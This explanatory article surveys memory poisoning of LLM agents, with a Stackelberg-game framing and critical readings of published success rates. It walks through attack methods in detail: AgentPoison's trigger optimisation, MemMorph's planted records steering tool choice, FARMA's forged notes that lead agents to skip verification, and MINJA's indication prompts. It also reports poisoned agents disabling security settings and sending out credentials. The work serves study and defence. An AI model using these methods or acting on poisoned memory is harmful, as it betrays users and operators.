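# Memory poisoning of LLM agents, and its model as a Stackelberg game

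## How agents keep memories, and what a Stackelberg game is

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model calls tools, reads web pages and files, and works through several steps towards a goal. The model itself retains nothing between sessions, because its weights (the numbers set by training) don't change and its context window (the text it can process at once) starts afresh each time. Many developers therefore give their agents a memory store, a database outside the model where the agent keeps entries across sessions. Memory poisoning means getting a false or malicious entry into that store so that it affects later sessions.

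An attacker who plants a poisoned entry once doesn't need to do anything more, because the agent will keep retrieving it on its own. The defender usually has to choose how to screen entries before knowing which attack will come. Some researchers model this order of moves as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment.

### The life of one entry

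*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), which describes a memory system of that name, gives the example of a user who mentions that she is vegetarian and avoids dairy. When she asks for dinner ideas in a later session, an agent without a memory store may well suggest chicken. The paper argues that a longer context window would only postpone the problem, because weeks of conversation outgrow any window. The one sentence about diet may also be buried in hours of talk about programming, where models make poorer use of it.

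*Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), divides what happens between the two sessions into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation turns some of the messages, tool outputs, plans and reasoning that passed through the agent into candidate entries. Evolution fits these candidates into the existing store by merging duplicates, resolving conflicts or dropping entries of little use. Retrieval brings entries back when the agent next has to act.

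In the 2025 version of Mem0, formation runs on each new pair of messages. The system gives a language model the new pair, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the whole conversation, and prompts it to extract facts worth keeping. The model shortens the remark about diet to one sentence. The system then retrieves the ten stored entries most similar to the new fact, and the model picks one of four operations: add the new fact, use it to update an old entry, delete an old entry that it contradicts, or do nothing.

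Other agents write at other moments. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels:

- an explicit command to remember something, which the agent carries out as given;
- a standing policy in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), such as to save whatever seems relevant;
- compaction, in which the agent condenses the session into a summary when the context window fills up or the session closes;
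- the conversion of a task just completed into a reusable procedure.

With an explicit command, the incoming text determines what is stored. In the other channels, the model chooses what to keep, so an attacker has to influence that choice. Dash and colleagues found that once the model decides to save something, typically nothing checks the content before it is stored.

### Embeddings and the k nearest entries

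The dinner question shares hardly a word with the entry about diet, so the system needs a measure of relevance that does not depend on matching words. It uses embeddings. An embedding is a vector, that is, a list of numbers, which represents a text in such a way that similar texts get nearby vectors. A separate and much smaller model, the text encoder, computes it. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity,

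$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

where the numerator multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), another memory system, embeds the query with the same encoder it used for the entries. It then computes the cosine between the query's embedding and that of every entry in the store, and places the k highest-scoring entries in the prompt. This k is the retrieval depth, which A-MEM mostly sets to 10.

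In an invented example with two coordinates (real embeddings have hundreds), the query "What should I cook tonight?" has the embedding (4, 3), whose length is 5.

| Entry | Embedding | Length | Product with query | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is vegetarian, avoids dairy | (3, 4) | 5 | 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Orders Thai food on Fridays | (5, 12) | 13 | 56 | 56/65 ≈ 0.86 |
| Writes mostly in Python | (−3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

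At k = 1, only the entry about diet reaches the prompt. At k = 2, the entry about Thai food does too, but the note on Python is still left out. Now suppose someone adds a fourth entry with the embedding (8, 6). It points in exactly the same direction as the query, so its cosine is 1 and it ranks first. At k = 2, the Thai food entry then drops out. The new vector's greater length has no effect because the formula divides by length. The formula also uses neither the entry's author nor its truth.

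*MEMSAD* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned entries, formally defines a memory-augmented agent this way, as a language model, a store, an embedding function and a number k, with retrieval by cosine similarity. Commercial systems can be more complex. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), the company's retrieval now combines semantic similarity with matching of keywords, names and other entities. An entry that ranks high on cosine similarity alone may rank lower in such a system, so a result proved for cosine ranking does not necessarily hold there.

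### What the store holds, and who words it

Dash and colleagues separate factual memory (preferences, policies, knowledge about the user's surroundings) from experience memory, which records past tasks and how they turned out, and procedural memory, which holds instructions that the agent follows when a matching task comes up. All three may be stored as plain text in the same database, but they affect the agent differently. A stored fact informs an answer, a record of a past success encourages the agent to do the same again, and a procedure specifies the steps. Dash and colleagues therefore consider procedural memory the more damaging target. It can also be harder to audit. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that an agent may compile one procedure from several earlier task records, so that no single record accounts for it.

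The wording of an entry also matters. The simplest design, a raw vector store, saves messages or documents verbatim next to their embeddings, so retrieval returns an attacker's text unchanged. Many systems instead pass the text through a language model before storing it.

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential memory system. It borrows from operating systems, which move data between a small fast memory and a large slow disk. The prompt serves as the fast memory and contains fixed instructions, an editable block of key facts and a queue of recent messages. Two stores sit outside the prompt: recall storage, a log of all messages, and archival storage, a database for texts of any length. The model moves text between these places by issuing function calls. When the prompt fills to, say, 70% of the context window, the system inserts a warning so that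 the model can save important information. At 100%, the system evicts a batch of messages, for example half of them, and writes a new summary from the old summary and the evicted messages. Letta's *Agent memory & architecture*, the documentation of an agent framework, describes the same division into text inside and outside the context window. The editable block is especially valuable to an attacker because it stays in the prompt permanently, so a false line there reaches every query without any retrieval.

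In A-MEM, the model writes keywords, tags and a description of the context for each new note, and the embedding covers these together with the original text. The model then compares the note with its nearest neighbours, links it to the ones that are related, and may revise the neighbours' keywords, tags and descriptions, replacing the old versions. One bad note can therefore change how the system describes entries that were sound when it stored them.

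Mem0's original design carried a related risk, since a false statement could lead the model to delete the true one that it contradicted. In April 2026 the company removed updating and deleting, so extraction now only adds entries, and a changed fact is stored alongside the old one. The stated reason was accuracy, not security, because overwriting had sometimes destroyed useful information. The change keeps a false statement from deleting a true entry, but false entries also remain, and a model that reads both has to choose between them. The new version also gives the agent's statements the same weight as the user's, so a claim that the agent merely repeated from a web page could be stored as the agent's own.

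A model that rewrites an agent's notes sometimes strengthens what an attacker plants. Lin and colleagues report an experiment by Mao and colleagues (2026) in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a fresh one. Some of the stored notes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and when the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

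### How memory poisoning differs from related attacks

Prompt injection is the better-known attack on agents. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the model follows it because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The payload must be in the context window each time for the attack to work. According to Dash and colleagues, memory poisoning differs because it needs only one successful write, after which the page that carried the payload need never appear again. Something derived from the payload does return to the prompt at retrieval, but it comes from the agent's own store and looks like prior knowledge, so a filter on incoming pages has nothing to inspect at that point. Lin and colleagues add that detection confined to a single turn cannot observe both the write and the later action.

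In practice, an injection is often the first step in poisoning an agent's memory. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) states that when untrusted content has a direct path to automatic, persistent writes, an injection that would otherwise end with the session can affect later ones. The weak point is then the write path, and an agent that saves nothing without approval does not have this weakness in the same form.

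The attack also resembles poisoning the document collection used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches passages from a collection, such as a company's manuals, to help a model answer. Both systems can use the same calculation to retrieve text, so tricks that exploit it in one also work in the other. In RAG, though, an operator normally loads the documents and the model only reads them, so the attacker has to get a document into the collection. An agent adds to its memory as it is used, so a conversation or a visited page may be enough to poison it. This difference matters little when the attacker can write to the memory store directly.

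In training-data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model's weights by adding bad examples to its training data, and every agent built on the model inherits the result. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that around 250 poisoned examples suffice even as models and datasets grow. Memory poisoning leaves the weights unchanged and affects only the agents that read the poisoned store. It also takes far fewer resources and is easier to undo. An operator can inspect the store and delete the bad entry, though this repairs the damage only if the agent has not already derived other entries from it.

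### Stackelberg games

In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (Market Structure and Equilibrium), which described a market where one firm chooses how much to produce and a second firm chooses after seeing the first one's decision. In the textbook case, with a straight-line demand curve and equal constant unit costs, the first firm produces twice as much as the second and earns twice the profit. The first firm has this advantage because it commits to an output it cannot change later, so the second firm's best option is to produce for the demand that remains. The second firm must also be able to see that choice, because otherwise the two in effect choose simultaneously and the first firm loses its advantage.

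The general form replaces firms with a leader and a follower. The leader commits to a strategy x, which may be a single action or a rule for choosing at random. The follower observes x and picks a best response, a reply that gives the follower the highest payoff against that x. There may be several equally good ones. Following the definition that Zhu (2025), in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, gives, and leaving out the players' private information, the leader's equilibrium strategy is

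$$x^*\in\arg\max_x\;\min_{y\in BR(x)} u_L(x,y),$$

where BR(x) is the set of the follower's best responses and $u_L$ is the leader's payoff. The minimum means that the leader expects ties to go against them. To solve the game one works backwards: first find the follower's reply to every possible x, then choose the x whose reply hurts the leader least. An equilibrium is that x together with the follower's best response to it.

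Suppose one guard must protect two storerooms, with goods worth 3 in the first and 1 in the second. A thief takes everything from an unguarded room and nothing from a guarded one, and the thief's gain is the owner's loss. If the guard always stands at the first room, the thief goes to the second and takes 1. The owner can do better by committing to choose the guard's room at random each day, with a ¾ chance of the first. The thief knows the odds but not where the guard is today. The first room is then worth 3 × ¼ = 0.75 to the thief on average, and the second 1 × ¾ = 0.75. Any other odds would make one room worth more than 0.75 to the thief, so this is the smallest average loss the owner can guarantee.

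Security researchers use the model because a deployed defence, such as a patrol pattern or a software filter, stays in place long enough for an attacker to watch it, probe it or read its code before attacking. Kim and colleagues list the best-known applications: patrol schedules at Los Angeles International Airport, the assignments of the US Federal Air Marshals Service, and the work of the US Coast Guard. They concede that real attackers seldom see everything, but defend the assumption as conservative, since a policy that works when part of it leaks will probably work in milder conditions. This is guaranteed when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as with the storerooms, where a thief who knows less or reasons badly cannot make the owner lose more than 0.75 on average. With other payoffs it is only likely, because a clumsy attacker may do damage that a calculating one would have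 had no reason to do.

Either the attacker or the defender can be the leader. In Zhu's application, a phishing attack, the sender of the message moves first. In *MEMSAD*, the defender leads by committing to a rule for accepting or rejecting memory entries. Whichever side leads, the classical theory makes strong assumptions, as Zhu points out: the payoffs are known, the players are fully rational, and the leader can predict the follower's reply. An airport has a limited number of gates to guard, and someone can put a value on each, but no one can list and value every sentence an attacker might plant in an agent's memory. To work out the best response, a defender therefore needs a more compact description of the possible attacks.

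## What a poisoned memory needs in order to succeed

A poisoned entry influences a later session only if the agent writes it to the memory store, retrieves it for a victim query (a later request whose answer or action the attacker wants to change) and then acts on it. Attacks with very different wording can be compared by how many of these steps they complete. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, give the example of a documentation page that falsely names an attacker's server as the official mirror for a software package. An agent that reads the page may not save the claim. If it does, the claim may still rank too low to be retrieved when a user asks for help installing the package. Even if the agent retrieves the claim, it may recommend the genuine site because something else in its context contradicts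 the claim.

### A rate for each stage

The injection success rate (ISR) is the share of attempts in which the agent stores the poisoned entry. For what happens afterwards, *MEMSAD* defines retrieval success (ASR-R), action success (ASR-A) and total success (ASR-T):

$$\text{ASR-R}=\frac{\text{victim queries with a poisoned entry among the } k \text{ retrieved}}{\text{all victim queries}}$$

$$\text{ASR-A}=P(\text{agent does what the attacker wants}\mid\text{it retrieved a poisoned entry})$$

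$$\text{ASR-T}=\text{ASR-R}\times\text{ASR-A}$$

Retrieval succeeds under ASR-R if at least one of the k retrieved entries is poisoned. ASR-A is a conditional probability that excludes queries for which retrieval failed. All three formulas assume the poisoned entries are already in the store. If an attacker must first get an entry written, the results must also be multiplied by the injection success rate.

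Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts. The agent stores the poisoned entry in 500 of them, retrieves it for the victim query in 200 of those, and does what the attacker wants in 120. Action success is 120/200 = 60%, but the attack works in only 120/1,000 = 12% of attempts.

Reported success rates need careful reading because they measure different stages of an attack. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that only requires sending the agent ordinary queries. They report a 98.2% injection success rate, which is how often the agent stored a malicious record, and a 76.8% success rate for eliciting the malicious reasoning afterwards. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) report success rates of 82% for retrieval and 63% end to end for AgentPoison, which assumes that the attacker can write to the memory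 store. Dividing 63 by 82 suggests that agents acted on about three quarters of the poisoned retrievals, but this estimate is rough because both figures summarise three different agents.

Multiplying stage rates also makes sense only if they describe the same text. Zang and colleagues ran four published attacks on four memory systems, using 100 test cases. When they adjusted the planted text to resemble future queries more closely, the share that the memory systems stored fell from 59.4% to 47.3%. Multiplying the original text's write rate by the adjusted text's retrieval rate would give an overall rate that neither version achieves. Their own method, PipePoison, tunes a single text against all three stages at once, using copies of agents that the attacker runs locally. Across twelve combinations of agent and memory system, its rate of changing the agent's behaviour was 19.1 percentage points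 higher than that of the strongest earlier attack.

### How often agents retrieve poisoned entries

*MEMSAD* measures retrieval on a store of 1,000 synthetic entries, such as reminders, calendar events and user preferences, with 100 victim queries and k = 5. The paper re-implements the attacks it tests, AgentPoison, MINJA and InjecMEM (which needs a single interaction with the agent), so the results may not hold for the originals. For example, its version of InjecMEM builds entries from eight templates.

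| Attack | What the attacker can do | Poisoned entries | ASR-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Write to the store and get a trigger into queries | 5 | 1.00 |
| MINJA | Send queries | 10 | 0.14 |
| InjecMEM | Interact once | 15 | 0.07 |

InjecMEM's low figure is, if anything, generous. The paper's formal definition allows a single-interaction attacker one entry, but the test uses fifteen.

AgentPoison's ASR-R of 1.00 depends on its trigger, a string of words that causes the poisoned entry to be retrieved when a query contains it. Earlier reproductions tested the attack with queries that lacked the trigger. Those queries had a cosine similarity of about 0.45 to the poisoned entries, and ASR-R was 0.25. With the trigger in the query, similarity rises to about 0.78 and ASR-R to 1.00. *MEMSAD* presents this as the correction of an evaluation error, and it matches the original specification,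 in which Chen and colleagues define success on queries that carry the trigger and want the agent to behave normally on all others. But this means the 1.00 is also a conditional rate, because someone has to put the trigger into the victim's query. *MEMSAD* acknowledges that this requires control of the user interface, a prompt injection or something similar. If a tenth of a user's queries carried the trigger, the overall rate would be 0.1 × 1.00 + 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.33.

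The size of the store matters because every benign entry competes for the same five places.

| ASR-R by number of entries | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison (with trigger) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MINJA | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| InjecMEM | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

AgentPoison's entries match the triggered queries so closely that benign entries never displace them. The other two attacks weaken as the store grows. *MEMSAD* attributes this to dilution, but dilution alone would normally produce a gradual decline. MINJA loses 10 percentage points as the store grows from 50 to 500 entries, then another 46 as it doubles to 1,000. The paper doesn't explain the sudden drop. The figures for 1,000 entries come from the main experiment, so a difference in set-up between it and the smaller tests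 may have contributed. The drop also falls within the range of a typical user's active store, which the paper puts at 100 to 1,000 entries. The table doesn't establish that a large store protects an agent against untriggered attacks.

Attackers can offset dilution by planting more entries. In a separate test, apparently on the 200-entry store, MINJA's ASR-R rose from 0.20 with two entries to 0.75 with twenty, and InjecMEM's rose from 0.10 with three to 0.60 with thirty. AgentPoison reached 0.80 with one entry and 1.00 with three. Extra copies may also help at the next stage. Dong and colleagues plant several similar records because an agent that sees more malicious examples imitates them more reliably.

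The paper also replaced part of the synthetic store with 82 passages from Wikipedia, kept the total at 1,000, and used 50 factual questions as victim queries. AgentPoison still scored 1.00. InjecMEM dropped to zero because its templates concern security and don't resemble factual questions, but MINJA rose from 0.14 to 0.58. *MEMSAD* concludes that agents whose memories all concern similar topics are more vulnerable. Another possible explanation is that more than 900 of the entries were filler unrelated to the questions, so few relevant entries competed with a poisoned one for the five places. If so, an agent is most exposed on topics where it has stored little genuine information, however varied the rest of its store is.

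### From retrieval to action

*MEMSAD* measured an ASR-A of 0.20 for AgentPoison and zero for MINJA and InjecMEM when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered in plain text. The rates were 0.90, 0.17 and zero with GPT-2, a 2019 model without safety training that the paper uses as an upper bound. The paper also projects ASR-A values of 0.68, 0.76 and 0.57 from the original publications. Total success is 0.68, 0.11 and 0.04 with these projected values, but 0.20 for AgentPoison and zero for the other two with the rates measured on GPT-4o-mini.

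The projection for MINJA may also count retrieval failures twice. *MEMSAD* multiplies ASR-R by 0.76, treating that figure as conditional on retrieval, but Dong and colleagues' 76.8% may cover all victim queries, including those for which retrieval failed.

Agents that can use tools were easier to steer. In *MEMSAD*'s test, GPT-4o-mini had access to email, a calendar, credentials, files and a security policy, and each attack was run on 50 queries. With AgentPoison, the agent retrieved a poisoned entry for 47 of them and did what the attacker wanted in 24. Its tool calls included 19 that disabled security settings, 14 that read sensitive files and seven that sent out credentials. *MEMSAD* reports 24/50 = 0.48 as ASR-A, but by the paper's definition that is the total success rate. The success rate when a poisoned entry was retrieved is 24/47 = 0.51. The two rates are close only because retrieval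 almost always succeeded.

The agent retrieved entries from MINJA and InjecMEM for only five of the 50 queries each, and never acted on them. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 7%, which is correct for total success across all 50 queries. But five retrievals without a success are compatible with a true ASR-A, the success rate once an entry is retrieved, as high as 52%. These attacks seldom worked in this set-up, mostly because the agent seldom retrieved the entries. The result provides little evidence of how an agent behaves after retrieving one, and none of how newer models would behave.

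### When the memory system rewrites entries

All the retrieval rates so far come from a raw vector store. *MEMSAD* repeated the test with Mem0, which rewrites text before storing it. ASR-R fell from 1.00 to 0.00 for AgentPoison, from 0.14 to 0.00 for MINJA, and from 0.07 to 0.05 for InjecMEM. The paper's explanation is that rewriting destroys the wording that makes AgentPoison's entries match the trigger. A retrieval rate alone can't confirm this, because it would also be zero if Mem0 had never stored the entries.

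Zang and colleagues measured separately how rewriting affects retrieval and found a much smaller effect. Agents retrieved the planted text 93.1% of the time when it was placed directly in the store, and 77.9% of the time after the memory system had processed it. These are averages over four attacks and four memory systems, including Mem0, so the loss on Mem0 alone may have been larger. The attacks also differ. AgentPoison optimises a specific string, whereas at least some of the attacks that Zang and colleagues tested make the planted text similar in meaning to the expected queries, and a summary is meant to preserve meaning. Rewriting therefore hinders an attack that depends on exact words much more than it hinders a plausible false statement about the right topic.

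### Exposure over many sessions

Since a poisoned entry stays in the store, even a low retrieval rate can add up. Suppose each query retrieves the entry with probability p, independently of the others. One query misses it with probability 1 − p, and all the queries in N sessions of q queries each miss it with probability (1 − p)^(Nq). The chance that it comes up at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^{Nq}.$$

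With MINJA's p of 0.14 and five queries a session, this gives 53% after one session and about 95% after four. For InjecMEM, where p is 0.07, passing 95% takes nine sessions. Xu and colleagues use a formula of the same form for the write stage, where p is the probability that one encounter with outside content leaves a retrievable poisoned entry in memory. They assume independent encounters and no detection or deletion, and caution that the result is not an estimate of risk in real deployments.

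*MEMSAD* calls the outcome of its formula "compromise", but ASR-R measures only retrieval. Estimating how often the attacker gets the desired action requires setting p to ASR-R × ASR-A. The result depends almost entirely on ASR-A, which the formula leaves out. For MINJA after four sessions, it is 89% with the projected ASR-A of 0.76, 38% with GPT-2's 0.17, and zero with the rate measured on GPT-4o-mini.

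The number of queries, q, should include only victim queries, because ASR-R is a share of those. If one query in five concerns the attacker's topic, four sessions contain four chances for retrieval instead of twenty, and the probability of retrieval drops from 95% to 45%.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. In these experiments, retrieval is deterministic once the store is fixed, so a given query retrieves the poisoned entry either every time or never. People also tend to return to the same subjects. In the extreme case, 14% of users would ask only questions that retrieve the entry, and the other 86% would never ask one. The average p would still be 0.14, but only 14% of users would have retrieved the entry after any number of sessions. Less extreme differences between users have a smaller effect, but the average over different users is always lower than the formula's value for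 the average user, because each increase in p adds less to the result than the one before.

The value of p may also change over time. It may fall as new benign entries compete with the poisoned one, or if a user deletes it. It may rise if an agent acts on the entry and writes new entries that repeat it. The calculation shows that a rate measured on single queries understates the danger of a persistent entry, but it is of little use for forecasting the risk to a particular agent without that agent's own action rate and mix of queries.

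### How much damage a success does

None of these rates distinguishes a trivial success from a disastrous one. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, propose a separate measure, counterfactual memory regret (CMR). They start two copies of an agent from the same state and write the correct note to one and an altered note to the other. The correct note might state that refunds above $500 need a supervisor's approval, and the altered one that the account has approval already. Both copies then carry out the same later tasks, with the note removed from everywhere except memory. Each task has a list of requirements, and the loss L is the share that the agent fails to meet. Regret is the expected difference between the two copies:

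$$\text{CMR}=\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{altered}}-L_{\text{clean}}\right].$$

Two attacks can have the same success rate but different regret. In a hypothetical example where every task has four requirements, two attacks each turn 40% of tasks from successes into failures and leave the rest unchanged. The first makes the agent miss one requirement in each affected task, so its regret is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The second makes the agent miss all four, so its regret is 0.40.

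Unlike a success rate, regret also counts tasks on which the agent does better with the altered memory. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-use tasks, MINJA had a success rate of 13.6% against GPT-4o, but its regret was −0.097, with zero inside the margin of error. AgentPoison's regret of −0.069 was clearly below zero, so on average the agent met more requirements with the poisoned memory than with the clean one.

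Attackers who aim for severity choose different alterations from those who aim for a high success rate. Zou and colleagues selected some alterations for success rate and others for regret, all from the same fixed set. Compared with a random choice, selecting for success raised the success rate by 17.8 percentage points but regret by only 0.013, whereas selecting for regret raised regret by 0.100. Their attack, MemHarm, had the highest regret in every main comparison, though its lead over the strongest rival on customer-service tasks was within the margin of error. An attacker needs resettable copies of a similar agent and a way to score its losses to make such a selection, which many attackers will not have.

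The measure gives every requirement of a task equal weight, so a wrong greeting can count as much as a wrong bank account. On AgentDojo, the requirements cover only the task that the user set, so regret does not increase if an agent completes this task and also sends the user's credentials to an attacker.

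## Attacks by writing to the store or talking to the agent

The first attacks on agents' memories required write access to the memory store. An attacker with this access chooses the exact wording of each entry, so the main difficulty is getting the agent to retrieve it. Later attacks work through conversation alone, so the agent writes the entry and the attacker can only influence what it writes.

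### AgentPoison: a trigger with its own region of embedding space

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that store past tasks as pairs of a query and its solution. For each new query, the agent retrieves the pairs whose queries have the most similar embeddings and imitates their solutions. The attacker adds a few pairs in which the query contains a trigger and the solution is harmful, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent. The attacker can do this by gaining access to a store hosted by an outside company, or by editing a publicly editable source that the agent relies on, such as Wikipedia. The victim's query must also contain the trigger, so the retrieval rates below hold only for triggered queries.

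A random string would make a poor trigger, because the rest of the query would largely determine the embedding and triggered queries would end up scattered among benign ones. Chen and colleagues instead search for a trigger t that solves

$$\min_t\; L_{\text{uni}}(t)+\lambda L_{\text{cpt}}(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{tar}}(t)\le\eta_{\text{tar}},\;\; L_{\text{coh}}(t)\le\eta_{\text{coh}},$$

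where the first two terms are

$$L_{\text{uni}}(t)=-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\|E(q\oplus t)-c_n\|,\qquad L_{\text{cpt}}(t)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\|E(q\oplus t)-\bar E(t)\|.$$

Q is a set of sample queries, q ⊕ t is the query q with the trigger t inserted, and E(q ⊕ t) is its embedding. c₁ to c_N are the centres of clusters of benign entries, and Ē(t) is the average embedding of the triggered queries.

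The uniqueness term, L_uni, is the negative of the average distance from the triggered queries to the benign clusters, so minimising it pushes the queries away from those clusters. The compactness term, L_cpt, is the average distance from the triggered queries to their centre, so minimising it pulls them together. The planted entries also contain the trigger and land in the same region, where they are the nearest neighbours of any triggered query. A query without the trigger stays among the benign entries and retrieves those.

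A small example shows why the attacker needs both terms. Suppose there is one benign cluster, centred at (0, 0), and λ is 1. One trigger sends two sample queries to (0, 15) and (0, −15). Both are 15 from the benign cluster, so L_uni is −15, but they are also 15 from their own average, so L_cpt is 15 and the total is 0. Another trigger sends them to (0, 10) and (0, 12). L_uni is then −11 and L_cpt is 1, for a total of −10. The attacker prefers the second trigger because its total is lower. Its queries are closer to the benign cluster, but a planted entry near (0, 11) would match both of them.

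The other two terms have upper limits. L_tar is the negative of the average probability that the model takes the harmful action after retrieval, so its limit sets a minimum for that probability. L_coh measures how improbable the triggered query is under GPT-2, and its limit keeps the trigger from looking like gibberish.

A trigger consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), so the attacker can't adjust it smoothly. Instead, the attacker starts with a phrase related to the agent's task and picks a token to replace. The attacker then uses the gradient of the first two terms to find promising replacements, discards those that do badly on the limits, and continues with the best few versions. The attacker needs full access to a text encoder, but not necessarily the victim's. Triggers tuned on one encoder also worked on others, including an OpenAI encoder whose internals are not public.

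| Agent | Entries in store | Planted entries | Poison rate | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% | 78–84% |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | 58–67% |
| Health records | 700 | 2 | 0.29% | 97–100% |

Each range covers four combinations of a retriever with either GPT-3.5 or Llama 3. Chen and colleagues report a poison rate below 0.1%, but the rate for their health-record agent is higher. Their retrieval rate is stricter than ASR-R because it counts a query only if every retrieved example is poisoned. On the question-answering agent with GPT-3.5, removing one of the two embedding terms lowered this rate from 65.5% to 25.5% (uniqueness) or 38.6% (compactness). A single planted entry still achieved 62% on average.

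The evidence for what happens after retrieval is weaker. On average, agents took the target action in 59.4% of successful retrievals. The paper reports an end-to-end success rate of 62.6%, well above the 48% that comes from multiplying the retrieval and action rates. Partial retrievals, which can still lead to harm, may explain some of the gap, and ordinary mistakes by the agents may explain more. In one test of the health-record agent with Llama 3, a rival attack, BadChain, had a retrieval rate of 31.1% and AgentPoison had 100%, but both had an end-to-end rate of 65.6%. That agent got only 37.7% of tasks right with a clean memory, so the end-to-end figure probably includes failures that neither attack caused.

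### Planted records that need no trigger

*MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses write access, without a trigger, to influence which tool an agent chooses. In one scenario, an agent dealing with a faulty server can either inspect the logs to find the cause or shut the server down. Both tools are legitimate, and the attacker wants the agent to pick the riskier one.

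The attacker first has a language model generate 200 queries that are likely to come up in the scenario, and groups their embeddings into three clusters. The attacker then writes three records that favour the riskier tool without ordering the agent to use it. One gives a statistic, one recounts a past incident and one recommends a practice. Next, the attacker edits each record to bring its embedding closer to the centre of one of the clusters. After each round of edits, the attacker runs a local copy of the agent to check that the record still steers the choice of tool.

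Memory systems often rewrite text before storing it. Changing scattered words tends to produce odd phrasing, and a rewriting model that smooths out the phrasing also removes the attack, so the attacker edits one clause at a time. Each record also carries a short label of a kind that language models treat as a sign of importance when they summarise.

Zhang and colleagues planted the three records among 300 benign ones in Mem0 and tested ten models, including Llama 3, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. Across three benchmarks, the agents chose the riskier tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks, including any in which they would have done so with a clean memory. The agents retrieved at least one planted record in more than 90% of tasks, partly because the attacker knew the scenario in advance and tuned the records to it. The retrieval rates for *MEMSAD*'s versions of the untriggered attacks were all much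 lower.

The records were more persuasive when they were of different types. In one test, making all three the same type reduced the attack's success rate from 78.6% to 59.4%. Retrieval also fell, from 93.8% to 81.5%, but that accounts for only part of the loss. A larger store weakened the attack too, and success fell to 43.1% with 2,000 benign entries.

Write access helped but wasn't essential. When Zhang and colleagues delivered the same records through conversation, the success rate was only 9.9 percentage points lower on average. Their attacker does need to know how the memory system rewrites entries, which is easy to find out for an open-source framework, but they concede that it may not be for a proprietary one.

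Another attack forges a record of the agent's own reasoning. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) consider agents that store notes on their decisions and consult them to avoid repeating work. For instance, an agent that has already validated a data source may reasonably skip the check next time. Their attack, FARMA, plants notes stating that the check is already complete. The agent then concludes on its own that it can skip the check, though the notes contain no instruction to do so.

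FARMA starts with three forged notes, written in the style and format of the agent's own. The attacker then adds ten more that cite the earlier ones as precedent, each describing a longer history of uneventful runs. The extra notes fill more of the k retrieved entries and make skipping the check look like established practice. The attacker doesn't need to read the store, but does need to label the notes as verified and as the agent's own work, which may not be possible through ordinary conversation.

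An attack counted as a success only if the agent acted safely with an empty memory and did what the attacker wanted with the forged notes. The attack worked in all 50 trials on a health-record agent importing patient data, with each of three models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Karamchandani and colleagues tested the two other agents only with GPT-4o-mini, where the attack made a question-answering agent skip its verification in 52% of trials and a shopping agent skip its product comparison in 48%.

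Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the difference to the other evidence in the prompt. The health-record agent had to choose between importing with and without validation, and its prompt contained little besides the forged notes. The question-answering agent's prompt also included two relevant passages, and the shopping agent's included three product listings. The set-up also favoured the attack in another way. The clean runs began with an empty store, so the forged notes apparently had no genuine ones to compete with in the poisoned runs.

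### MINJA: getting the agent to write the record

MINJA, the attack by Dong and colleagues, requires no write access. It targets agents that save each query and their reasoning about it in a store shared by all users. The attacker is an ordinary user who wants the agent to confuse two things, for example to answer any question about one patient with another patient's data. A record can cause this by pairing an innocent question about the first patient with reasoning that leads to the second patient's data. The agent wouldn't produce that reasoning from the innocent question alone.

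The attacker therefore needs a bridging step, a claim that connects the two patients, such as that the first patient's data are now stored under the second patient's number. This step comes at the start of the reasoning and has to be general, because the attacker can't predict what the victim will ask. To get the agent to write it, the attacker adds an indication prompt to an innocent question. The indication prompt is a short chain of reasoning that leads the agent to state the bridging step itself and continue from there.

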